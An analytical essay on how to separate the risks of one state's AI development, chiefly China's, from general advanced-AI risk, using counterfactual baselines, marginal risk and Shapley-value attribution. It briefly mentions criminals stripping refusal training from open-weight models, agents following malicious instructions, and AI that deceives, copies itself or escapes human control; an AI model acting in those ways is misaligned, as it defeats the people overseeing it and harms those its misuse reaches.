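# Measuring the risks of one state's AI development separately from the risks of advanced AI in general

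## Why people try to separate one state's AI risk from AI risk in general

Governments, companies and researchers often describe the danger of artificial intelligence as coming from a particular country. Officials in Washington speak of the risk from Chinese AI, and officials in Beijing of the risk from American AI. Some of that risk would exist whoever built the systems, since capable AI makes many harmful acts easier and may behave in ways its makers never intended. The rest comes from how a state's companies and agencies develop and use AI. Separating the two is mostly a problem of causal reasoning, and nobody has a settled method for it.

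In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company publishes a capable model that anyone can download. A criminal in a third country downloads it, removes the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records for ransom. The hospital cancels operations for two weeks. It is difficult to say how much of that harm is due to AI, how much to the open release, and how much to China.

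The criminal might have managed the attack without any model, only more slowly, so AI accounts only for the extra damage or the extra chance of success. If the company had kept the model on its own servers and sold access to it, it might have spotted the attack and cut the customer off, and to that extent the harm is due to the release. A company in another country might also have released such a model, since OpenAI and the French company Mistral have both published models for download. A table kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists both companies' models along with Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model that Alibaba offered only through its own interface. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Beijing company Z.ai delayed the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Open release and Chinese origin often go together, but they are separate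 facts. The harm attributable to China, which could be a lot or almost nothing, comes from whatever in the Chinese setting made this release more likely, or less guarded, than it would have been elsewhere.

The three answers need not add up to 100%. If the attack would have failed without AI, and would also have failed with a closed model, then AI and the model's openness each account for all of the harm. China's "share" has no meaning until someone specifies what to compare the actual events with.

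### The terms

Risk here means the probability and severity of a stated harm over a stated period. An invented example is a 2% chance that criminals using a downloaded model shut a hospital for over a week during 2027. "Chinese AI is risky" does not qualify because it gives no harm, probability or period. Analysts sometimes multiply probability by severity to get an expected loss, so that a 2% chance of losing $50 million counts the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. This is convenient, but it can make a remote catastrophe look equal to a common nuisance, and few governments would treat those alike. The length of the period also matters. If one country reaches a dangerous capability six months after another, the delay greatly affects a comparison of their risks over the next six months but has little effect on one over the next twenty years.

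Advanced AI means general-purpose models at or near the best available capability, together with agents, which are programs built on these models that let them carry out long tasks by themselves. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse to give harmful help or stop users from getting it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards. A developer that controls access can monitor users, ban them, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses all of these options once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it easily.

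Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm, as in the hospital case. Loss of control is AI systems acting against the intentions of their developers and operators in ways people cannot correct. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from officials and scientists and found both concerns in both countries. A Chinese standards committee, for instance, told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans or to copy or modify itself. Wasil and Durgin chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection isn't evidence of how common the view is. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, took a more methodical approach. They coded 44 government and company documents in the original languages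 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before President Trump rescinded the executive order on AI that supplied much of the American material, and overlap in the documents doesn't establish that the two countries handle these risks in similar ways.

The overlap is limited, which affects any attempt to measure risk. Wasil and Durgin noted that the same Chinese committee lists content inciting people to overthrow the socialist system among the main security risks of AI. Most American analysts would say the harm is the suppression of such content. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about its risk, because they count different things as harms.

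General risk is roughly the risk that would remain if a typical developer with the same capability took the state's place. State-specific risk is the actual risk minus the general risk. It can be negative, since a state may well be more careful than the typical developer.

### What depends on the answer

When any developer could create a danger, it makes sense for the rules to cover every developer. If the hospital's attacker could have used any good open-weight model, a common standard for testing models before release would cover them all, whether Chinese, American or French. Chan argued for joint guidelines on these grounds in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. Without such guidelines, he wrote, criminals and terrorists can look for the least restrictive system in either country, which he called "safety arbitrage".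 He also wanted the two governments to share information about groups that try to misuse models, and to set up a hotline for crises. Qi Haotian, replying in the same collection, broadly agreed but put more weight on circumstances. He argued that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders freely. If he is right, part of the risk attributed to a model comes from conditions in the place where someone uses it, which may be neither China nor the United States.

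Shared rules are a poor defence against a state that intends harm, such as one whose intelligence services use AI to break into foreign networks. Its government has little reason to follow them. Export controls on advanced chips, bans on government purchases of the state's models, and deterrence through threats of retaliation may work better.

Confusing the risks of one state's AI with the risks of AI in general can lead to policies that cost businesses money without reducing the danger. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) raised the possibility that the Trump administration will ban Chinese models, and described companies that a ban would affect. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models hosted on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco startup that sells AI agents to run businesses, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its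 work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. A ban might protect such firms from a flaw hidden in a model. It would not protect a hospital from a criminal abroad who already has a copy of the model and is already breaking the law. Chip controls might delay the next Chinese model, but they would not stop people from using models that are already public.

American policy treats some AI risks as specific to China and others as shared. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These tests look for something specific to one state, but they can show how much of the result is specific only if American models are asked the same questions. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing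 on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel makes sense only if some of the danger is common to both countries.

Earlier the same month, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing rejected the charge, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) had cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese camps. A government can talk to a rival about accidents and restrict its industry without contradiction. But how much effort each policy deserves depends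 on the size of the risk it addresses, and no one has published a sound estimate of either risk.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The capability gap is one input that has been quantified. It matters because a criminal who already has a good model gains little from a second one that is no better, and because the gap gives defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities spread.

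The usual measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Epoch AI found that every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an advocacy piece written almost two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

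In July 2026, AISI reported that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI was comparing open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but both of the open models were Chinese and the closed models they matched were American. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second estimate weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also warned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that in a later British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese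 company Moonshot AI, beat the earlier open models but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, which gives some reason for AISI's caution.

These figures are less certain than they look. AISI placed one model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven on the simulated break-ins, while the American standards institute NIST put it about eight months behind overall, according to Inc. Russia. The estimates differ partly because the two bodies test different things and partly because of how the gap is calculated. Companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model seldom scores exactly the same as an American one, so the analyst has to choose which American model to compare it with. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in July. The gap is six months against the January model and two months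 against the May model. If the analyst draws a line between the two American scores, the gap is four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 set out these three options and preferred fitting smooth lines, which seems right, though most headlines omit the method.

Gaps in scores are an even worse measure. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% in early October 2026, down from about 9% in May. The 3% compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. Stanford's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The April and May figures cannot both describe the same gap, and neither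 converts into months. It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

A capability lag of four to eight months is a fair estimate for 2026, but the lag alone is little guide to risk. An open model that is six months behind may pose a greater misuse risk than a better model with working safeguards.

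The gap has nonetheless become a policy argument. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks factors other than model capability, such as electricity, add to the fear of China catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips. Qian is persuasive on electricity but gives rather little attention to cyber skills, where AISI did measure a narrowing of the gap.

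### Whose evidence it is

Most of the published work on this subject is American, and most of it is about China. Some of the writers have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has argued for tighter chip controls and has said that Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the controls and illicit distillation. Anthropic's stake doesn't make its argument wrong, but confirmation from someone with less to gain would make it more credible. Siddiqui and colleagues offer an even-handed comparison, but they are also based in Britain and the United States.

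The larger problem is that state-specific risk is the difference between the risk from one state's developers and the risk from comparable developers elsewhere, and this literature mostly measures only the first. If a tester finds that a Chinese model helps with a cyberattack, the finding counts towards China's share only to the extent that a comparable developer's model elsewhere would have helped less, and often nobody has checked. Outsiders also see little of how Chinese companies handle safety internally, so a company that publishes nothing about safety may be doing nothing, or may be doing work it doesn't publish. The literature may therefore overstate China's share by including dangers common to all developers, and may also understate it by missing dangers that only an insider could report.

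Chinese officials make the same kind of argument in reverse. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" threatened China's political security, The Korea Times reported. He cited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find and weaponise software flaws.

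## Choosing what to compare the state with

Chen Yixin warned about American AI as a danger to China's political security, while American officials who warn about Chinese AI mostly mean a danger to Americans. No single number could measure both dangers, so an analyst has to state first which harm they are measuring, who would suffer it and over what period.

The harm has to be something that happens to people, such as deaths or a week without electricity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A score on a hacking test leaves out who would attack, what they would attack and how the attack would cause damage.

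An estimate of harm can depend more on whose harm it counts than on any fact about the technology. If the Chinese police use AI to track dissidents, that could be the largest item in a count of harm to Chinese citizens, but it would add little to a count of harm to Americans unless the police also track people in the United States. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assesses threats to American national security, including a Chinese system that can suppress dissent on a large scale. One of Remler's reasons for including it is that the Communist Party's wish to control the internet at home leads it to shape internet rules abroad. This could harm Americans, but much less than the suppression harms dissidents, and an estimate shouldn't treat the two harms as the same.

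The same problem arises with American systems. American military AI may make Americans safer and Chinese people less safe, so the same system can reduce risk when only harm to Americans is counted and increase it when only harm to Chinese people is counted. Counting harm to everyone applies the same standard to both states, though a government deciding how to protect its own citizens may reasonably want to count only harm to them.

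### Three worlds

In this example, the harm is a cyberattack that uses AI and kills at least 100 people anywhere in the world during the next ten years. The analyst compares the actual world with two imagined ones. All the values are invented.

| World | What happens in it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The state builds no advanced AI, and other states have adjusted | 6% |
| R1 | A reference developer stands in the state's place, with the same capability but its own safeguards, release policy and uses | 8% |
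| R2 | The state develops and uses AI as it actually does | 9% |

The state's whole contribution is the actual risk minus the risk without its AI, R2 − R0, which is three percentage points. To divide that contribution, add R1 and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

R2 − R0 = (R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1)

Moving R0 to the other side gives

R2 = R0 + (R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1)

or, with the invented values, 9 = 6 + 2 + 1.

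The background risk is R0. The ordinary contribution, R1 − R0, is the risk that the reference developer would add with the same capability. These two add up to the general risk, which is 8% in this case. The state-specific risk is R2 − R1.

A critic who compared only R0 and R2 would blame the state for three points of risk, although any typical developer of the same ability would have added two of them. If the state were unusually careful and the actual risk were 7%, its state-specific risk would be minus one point. Its AI would still raise the world's risk by one point, from 6% to 7%.

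R0 and R1 cancel out, so the equation holds whatever numbers go into it and cannot be used to check an estimate. Nobody can observe either of the imagined worlds. Lowering R1 from 8% to 7% doubles the state-specific risk even if the state does nothing differently.

The background risk, R0, is hard to estimate because other people would have behaved differently if the state had not developed AI. Without Chinese open-weight models, the firms and criminals that use them would have looked for something else. R0 might be 5% if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, 6% if open models from other countries replaced the Chinese ones, or 4% if American companies slowed down because they had no close competitor. R0 also depends on the period, because other countries would have little time to replace the Chinese models within six months, but somebody probably would over ten years.

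R1 requires a definition of a typical developer. It is fairer to write this reference developer down as a list of practices, such as which tests it runs before a release and whether it publishes the weights, and then to put that same developer in each state's place. An average of the companies with the best models would mostly reflect American practice, because most of those companies are American, and the United States would then have almost no state-specific risk however it behaved. The list must also cover how the AI is used. Many governments break into foreign networks, so if the reference developer's government never did, all hacking by China or the United States would count as specific to that state.

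The method also counts one state's specific risk as part of another state's background risk. When it is applied to the United States, the actual risk is still 9%, because it is the same world. Without American advanced AI the risk might be 4%, and with the reference developer in America's place it might be 8.5%, so the American state-specific risk is half a percentage point. That half point is also part of China's background risk of 6%, since American AI still exists when only China's is missing. The "general" risk in an assessment of China therefore includes any risk the United States adds by doing worse than a typical developer.

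Holding capability equal also has a drawback. Some American complaints about China concern how its companies got good models so quickly, for instance by distillation. The reference developer has the same capability by definition, so any danger from China reaching that capability sooner is counted in the ordinary contribution. Someone who thinks distillation is the main problem should use a different R1, in which the developer has only the capability it could have reached without distillation.

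### Whether a comparison is necessary

Remler would rather measure what Chinese systems can do, regardless of what other systems can do. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He also thinks rankings are bad for policy, because they make Washington complacent when its lead grows and defeatist when the lead shrinks.

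Remler is right about warnings. A hospital's security staff need to know whether a model that anyone can download can now break into systems like theirs. Knowing how many months it trails the best American model is of little use to them. A government can set a threshold for such an ability in advance, test each new model against it and issue a warning when one crosses it. Remler wants the US Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By his count, the department had published three by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late.

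But a threshold test can't show how much of the danger is specific to China. Remler accepts that some of the risks come with any capable AI that lacks good safeguards, but writes that the most significant ones are products of China's political system. Measuring Chinese systems alone can't support that claim, because it compares the size of state-specific risks with that of general ones. His most striking number is also a comparison, since it shows that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He offers it as one of the findings that show why risk should be understood in absolute terms, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion.

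Part of the dispute is about what "relative" means. The relative measurement Remler dislikes ranks states by their capabilities. State-specific risk is the difference in the probability of a stated harm between two worlds, measured in percentage points, as absolute risk is. A government needs the absolute risk, R2, to decide whether the danger is worth acting on, and the state-specific risk, R2 − R1, to decide how far to direct the action at one state.

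Ratios like Remler's are harder to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage can describe very different numbers of victims. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks, for example, would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. "Twelve times more likely" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1.2%, or from 5% to 60%.

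### Marginal risk in the debate on open models

People debating open-weight models have already had to choose comparison worlds to assess what they call marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines this as the extra risk that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model that gives out biological facts already on Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk.

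Their method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then sets out how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond to any increase, and lists the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't by itself establish that open models increase the risk.

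They worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular person and many of the models ran on an ordinary phone. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024. Open models have since become much better at cyberattacks, so it is now useful mainly as an example of the method.

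Kapoor and colleagues also allowed for hypothetical baselines, such as a world in which the developer had kept the same model behind its own interface. This is close to R1. The danger of open release counts as an ordinary contribution if the reference developer publishes its weights, and as specific to the state if it doesn't. Analysts could therefore get a large or a small Chinese share from the same evidence, depending on the release policy they assume, so they should calculate the share both ways. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the closed version would have been safe, because users can sometimes get round its safeguards too.

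AI companies have since adopted marginal risk in their safety policies, and they measure it against various baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists baselines such as human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

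The difference grows large over time. Suppose each new model adds half a percentage point to the risk from the models already available, and a company releases any model that adds less than one point. After ten releases, the total risk has risen by five points, even though every model passed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected. Comparing each model with a baseline without modern AI would have revealed the rise.

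Comparison with competitors can also become an excuse. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had already warned that each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. GovAI adds that the reasoning is sometimes false. Accidents such as harmful medical advice tend to increase with the number of users, so a company that weakens its safeguards to match a rival's probably adds harm.

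A state can excuse the risks of its own models by pointing to models from other states. Chinese and American companies, for example, can each point to the other country's models already on the market. If the baseline also includes the state's own earlier models, the risk they added counts as background risk, so a state could make its share look small by releasing dangerous models early.

An analyst can avoid this by stating whether R0 is the risk in a world where the state never built advanced AI or in one where it stops today. The first suits a judgement of the state's responsibility for the past. The second is relevant to a decision about chip controls, because it includes the models that anyone can already download. In the invented example, R0 might be 6% if the state had never built advanced AI and 7% if it stopped now, and no policy towards its future models could remove that extra percentage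 point.

A comparison made on the day of release also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but that later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. It also reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with these baselines. Without such comparisons, there is little evidence for estimating R1.

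### Why the shares need not add up

Every calculation so far has removed or replaced one state. Doing this for two states in turn can give results that add up to more than the total risk.

Suppose each of two states has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it alone builds advanced AI. If both build it, assume that each skips some tests to stay ahead of the other, which raises its chance to 15%. Whether real states race in this way is a question for models of racing behaviour. If the two chances are independent, the probability that neither state causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, so the chance that at least one does is 27.75%.

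Removing either state ends the race and leaves the other with its original 10% risk, a reduction of 17.75 percentage points. The reductions for the two states add up to 35.5 points, which is more than the 27.75% total risk when both are racing. Each figure is correct, but both include the benefit of ending the race, so adding them counts that benefit twice.

The savings from removing each developer can also add up to far less than the total risk. One reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, disputes the idea that each of three developers must account for about a third of the risk. In its example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers this to 96%, a saving of only 3.2 percentage points, and the three savings sum to 9.6 points. Each developer could truthfully claim that stopping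 alone would hardly change the risk.

The problem also arises outside catastrophes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gives a business example in which a figure is the product of two numbers, controlled by different departments, and an exchange rate. The three numbers go from 4, 1 and 1 to 5, 12 and 1.5, so the product rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Resetting each number to its old value in turn, while keeping the others at their new values, gives contributions of 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5, more than the actual increase.

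### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing such totals in 1953, for sharing out what a group of players wins by cooperating. To apply it to the two states, we assume that they start building AI one after the other. The first state raises the risk from zero to 10%, and the second raises it from 10% to 27.75%, an addition of 17.75 points. We then reverse the order and average the two results for each state. Each state's share is (10 + 17.75) ÷ 2, or 13.875 points, and the two shares add up to the full 27.75 points.

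With more actors, the method averages over every possible order. In the business example, the contributions are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions: the shares sum to the total, actors who make the same difference get the same share, an actor who never makes a difference gets nothing, and an actor's shares of two separate harms add up to its share of the combined harm.

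These conditions are reasonable, but they leave out much of what people care about when they assign responsibility. Suppose one of the two states hurried only because the other did. Both still get 13.875 points, because the calculation uses only the risk for each combination of states and does not account for who started the race.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the actors. Suppose that two of the three developers with an 80% risk each are American and the third is Chinese. Treating them as three companies gives each about 33.1 points, so the American companies together get 66.1. Treating them as two countries gives the United States 57.6 points and China 41.6. China's share rises by more than eight points, although no company has done anything differently. An analyst who wants to blame one of the countries can therefore choose the method that gives it the larger share.

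The method is also difficult to use because it needs so much information. For two states, it requires estimates of the risk with neither, with each alone and with both. For ten actors, it requires an estimate for each of 1,024 combinations, nearly all of which have never existed.

Even a perfect Shapley value would not separate state-specific risk from general risk. In the two-state example, suppose a reference developer in either state's place would have raced just as hard. Then R1 equals R2 and neither state has any state-specific risk, although each has a Shapley share of 13.875 points. If the reference developer would not have raced, and its rival would then not have raced either, both would have stayed at 10%, for a joint risk of 19%. Each state's state-specific risk would then be 8.75 points. These two figures can't be added together either, because each includes the whole increase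 in risk from the same race.

### What climate research can offer

Governments have already asked scientists to divide responsibility for a shared danger among countries. According to documents of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, Brazil proposed during the 1997 Kyoto negotiations that industrialised countries cut their combined emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020, and share the cut according to each country's responsibility for climate change. Governments never used the proposal to set targets, but it led to a series of expert meetings and model comparisons, which UNFCCC papers also describe.

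According to Enting's lecture slides, *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, the "Brazilian proposal" leaves scientists to decide what quantity to measure, which years of emissions to count, and how to handle non-linear effects. An effect is non-linear when the result of one more tonne of carbon dioxide depends on how much is already in the air. For each year of emissions, Enting's method works out how much a little more emission would change the warming in a chosen later year, then multiplies that sensitivity by the country's emissions in the earlier year. The country's responsibility is the sum of these results. Two countries that emitted the same amount in the same year therefore get the same responsibility for those emissions.

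Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods of handling the non-linear effects and judged the two they call marginal and time-sliced the most suitable. In their examples, the choice of method typically moved the results by no more than a few percent, about a fifth of the range that came from other choices, such as the climate model and the gases to include. *Uncertainties in the Brazilian proposal* likewise found that policy choices affected countries' contributions at least as much as the scientific uncertainties it examined. For climate, then, the mathematics of dividing responsibility is a fairly small part of the problem, though *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* describes the decision to include non-linear effects or use a simplified linear system as political.

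A more recent study closely resembles the two-state calculation. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement had raised the probability of 213 heatwaves. For each producer, they first compared the probability with all the producers to the probability with only that one missing. They then compared the probability with none of the producers to the probability with that one alone. The two answers differ because the effects are non-linear, so they took the average. The producers' shares were consistent with the total for every heatwave but one, which they dropped.

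For two actors, this average is always the Shapley value. Each of the two states would get 17.75 points when the analyst removes it from the race and 10 when the analyst adds it to a world with neither, so the average is again 13.875. With three or more actors, the shortcut can fail. For the three developers with an 80% risk each, it gives 41.6 points per developer, or 124.8 in all, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%.

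The method of division can matter more for AI than it seems to for climate. Quilcaille and colleagues subtract one company's emissions, leave everyone else's unchanged, and use established physics for most of the remaining calculation. Estimating R0 for AI requires guessing how rival states and companies would have reacted. AI also has only a few leading developers, and the interaction between two of them may have as large an effect as anything either does alone. In the two-state example, the choice of method changes a state's share from 10 points to 17.75.

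Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system for monitoring a single AI system, and write its risk as the approximate sum of contributions from its data, hardware and models. They call this split "operational" and do not claim that the parts are causally independent, or that each part's effect could be uniquely identified from the system's behaviour. Their procedure counts any interaction between the parts as part of these contributions. That may be good enough for deciding which component to fix, but two governments in a dispute are likely to disagree about the interaction. For the two states, it would be more honest to report 10 points for each alone and 7.75 for the combination, without dividing the 7.75 between them.

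## Deciding which risks belong to the state

Analysts usually begin with a list of complaints about a country's AI, and then have to decide how much of each would exist if someone else had built the systems. Remler drew up one of the more detailed lists for China. He divides the threats into three "domains" by the kind of power involved: kinetic (physical force), cognitive (what people believe and perceive) and economic-technological (control over resources, technologies and markets). He divides each domain into two "vectors", depending on whether the Communist Party itself uses the AI or benefits as the AI spreads abroad. The examples in the table are his.

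| Domain | Direct use by the state | Proliferation and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic | *Military modernisation.* Beihang University, a research partner of the Chinese army, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms | *Proxy empowerment.* Hackers in Russia, Iran or North Korea can download a capable model and strip its safeguards |
| Cognitive | *Information control.* Leaked prompts from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu told models to sort content into 38 categories for monitoring public opinion | *Systemic presence.* Cursor and Windsurf, two coding tools popular in Silicon Valley, have built in models from Z.ai |
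| Economic-technological | *Industrial dominance.* More than 20 large state-owned companies began integrating a DeepSeek model within weeks of its release | *Economic leverage.* A ministry in a developing country that has adapted a Chinese model to its national data can't easily switch to another |

This is a good way to find gaps in policy. For example, a government that pays for tools to detect AI-generated propaganda can see that it has dealt with only part of one category. But most of the categories would fit any large state with good AI, so the table can't be used to separate Chinese risks from general ones. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped the American military with targeting in Iran in 2026, enabling strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A ministry that had built its systems on an American model would also find it hard to switch to another.

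Remler counts threats to Americans, so he has good reason to leave American weapons out of his table. But the danger in his military category then comes largely from China being a rival with capable AI, and a democratic rival would pose some of it too.

The list also can't support his ranking of the risks produced by China's political system above those inherent in any capable AI. He doesn't estimate the size of either, and the list omits most of the inherent risks because he mostly leaves dangers such as uncontrolled autonomous behaviour to other researchers.

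### What Chinese officials count as a risk

China has its own list, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a "toolbox" of principles and guidelines rather than binding law. The second version adds technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the second version as a guide to what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers fear, and found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

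Western safety researchers would recognise both concerns, but they might be surprised to find challenges to the social order on the same list. The warning, quoted in China Daily (2025), is that AI is speeding up the restructuring of traditional industries and "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education".

Remler cites this entry to argue that Chinese AI governance is "an instrument of political control" and has little to do with safety in the Western sense. That seems too strong for the framework as a whole, given what Sheehan and Singer found in it. The passage is about jobs, families and schools, and many Western politicians also worry about what AI will do to jobs. But "social order" is vague, and other Chinese rules do treat dissent as a harm, so an official could read the phrase as covering political criticism.

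The two meanings belong in different parts of an estimate. If a Chinese model replaces a translator, an American model would probably have replaced her too, so the loss of her job is part of the general risk. If the harm is defined as people reading criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, Chinese censorship reduces it and foreign models increase it. An analyst who accepted that definition would find that Chinese AI has a negative state-specific risk here, while one who considers the censorship itself the harm would find a positive one.

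Chinese officials also object to the American assessments. When three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the charge a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" and objected to turning technology into a political tool, according to Shepard (2026), *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

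The officials have a point about the purpose of such work. Remler wants more assessments partly so that the government can act on them, and he complains that the Commerce Department published its three without promoting them through diplomacy. But an assessment can serve a policy and still be accurate, and neither official, as reported, disputed a particular detail of the charge. Their objection is a reason to check whether the assessors would have reached the same verdict on an American company.

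### A test for one risk at a time

One way to check is to ask whether the risk would be the same size if the reference developer had built the system. If so, the risk is general, and if it would disappear, it is specific to the state. Often the risk would shrink, in which case the part that disappears is specific to the state and the rest is general. The risk might also grow, which means the state is doing better than a typical developer.

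The question can only be answered for one pathway at a time, because the same model can censor history, leak a customer's data and help a hacker. The cases that follow assume that the reference developer tests its models before release, trains them to refuse dangerous requests, and hands over customers' data only when a court in its own country orders it to. They also assume that no government tells the developer which political opinions its models may express.

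### Censorship and intelligence laws

Remler notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". Technical standards turn such rules into tests that companies must pass. One such standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic national safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. A student who asks a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square massacre may therefore get a refusal or a false account. The reference developer is under no such rules, so nearly all of this harm is specific to China.

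Remler thinks some of the bias could come from the training data without anyone having designed it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored well on Chinese tests of whether a model can spot text that breaks Chinese content rules, and he attributes this to bias in Chinese-language data and in the tests. A small part of the bias might therefore remain in a reference developer's model, since training on the same Chinese text would produce some of it.

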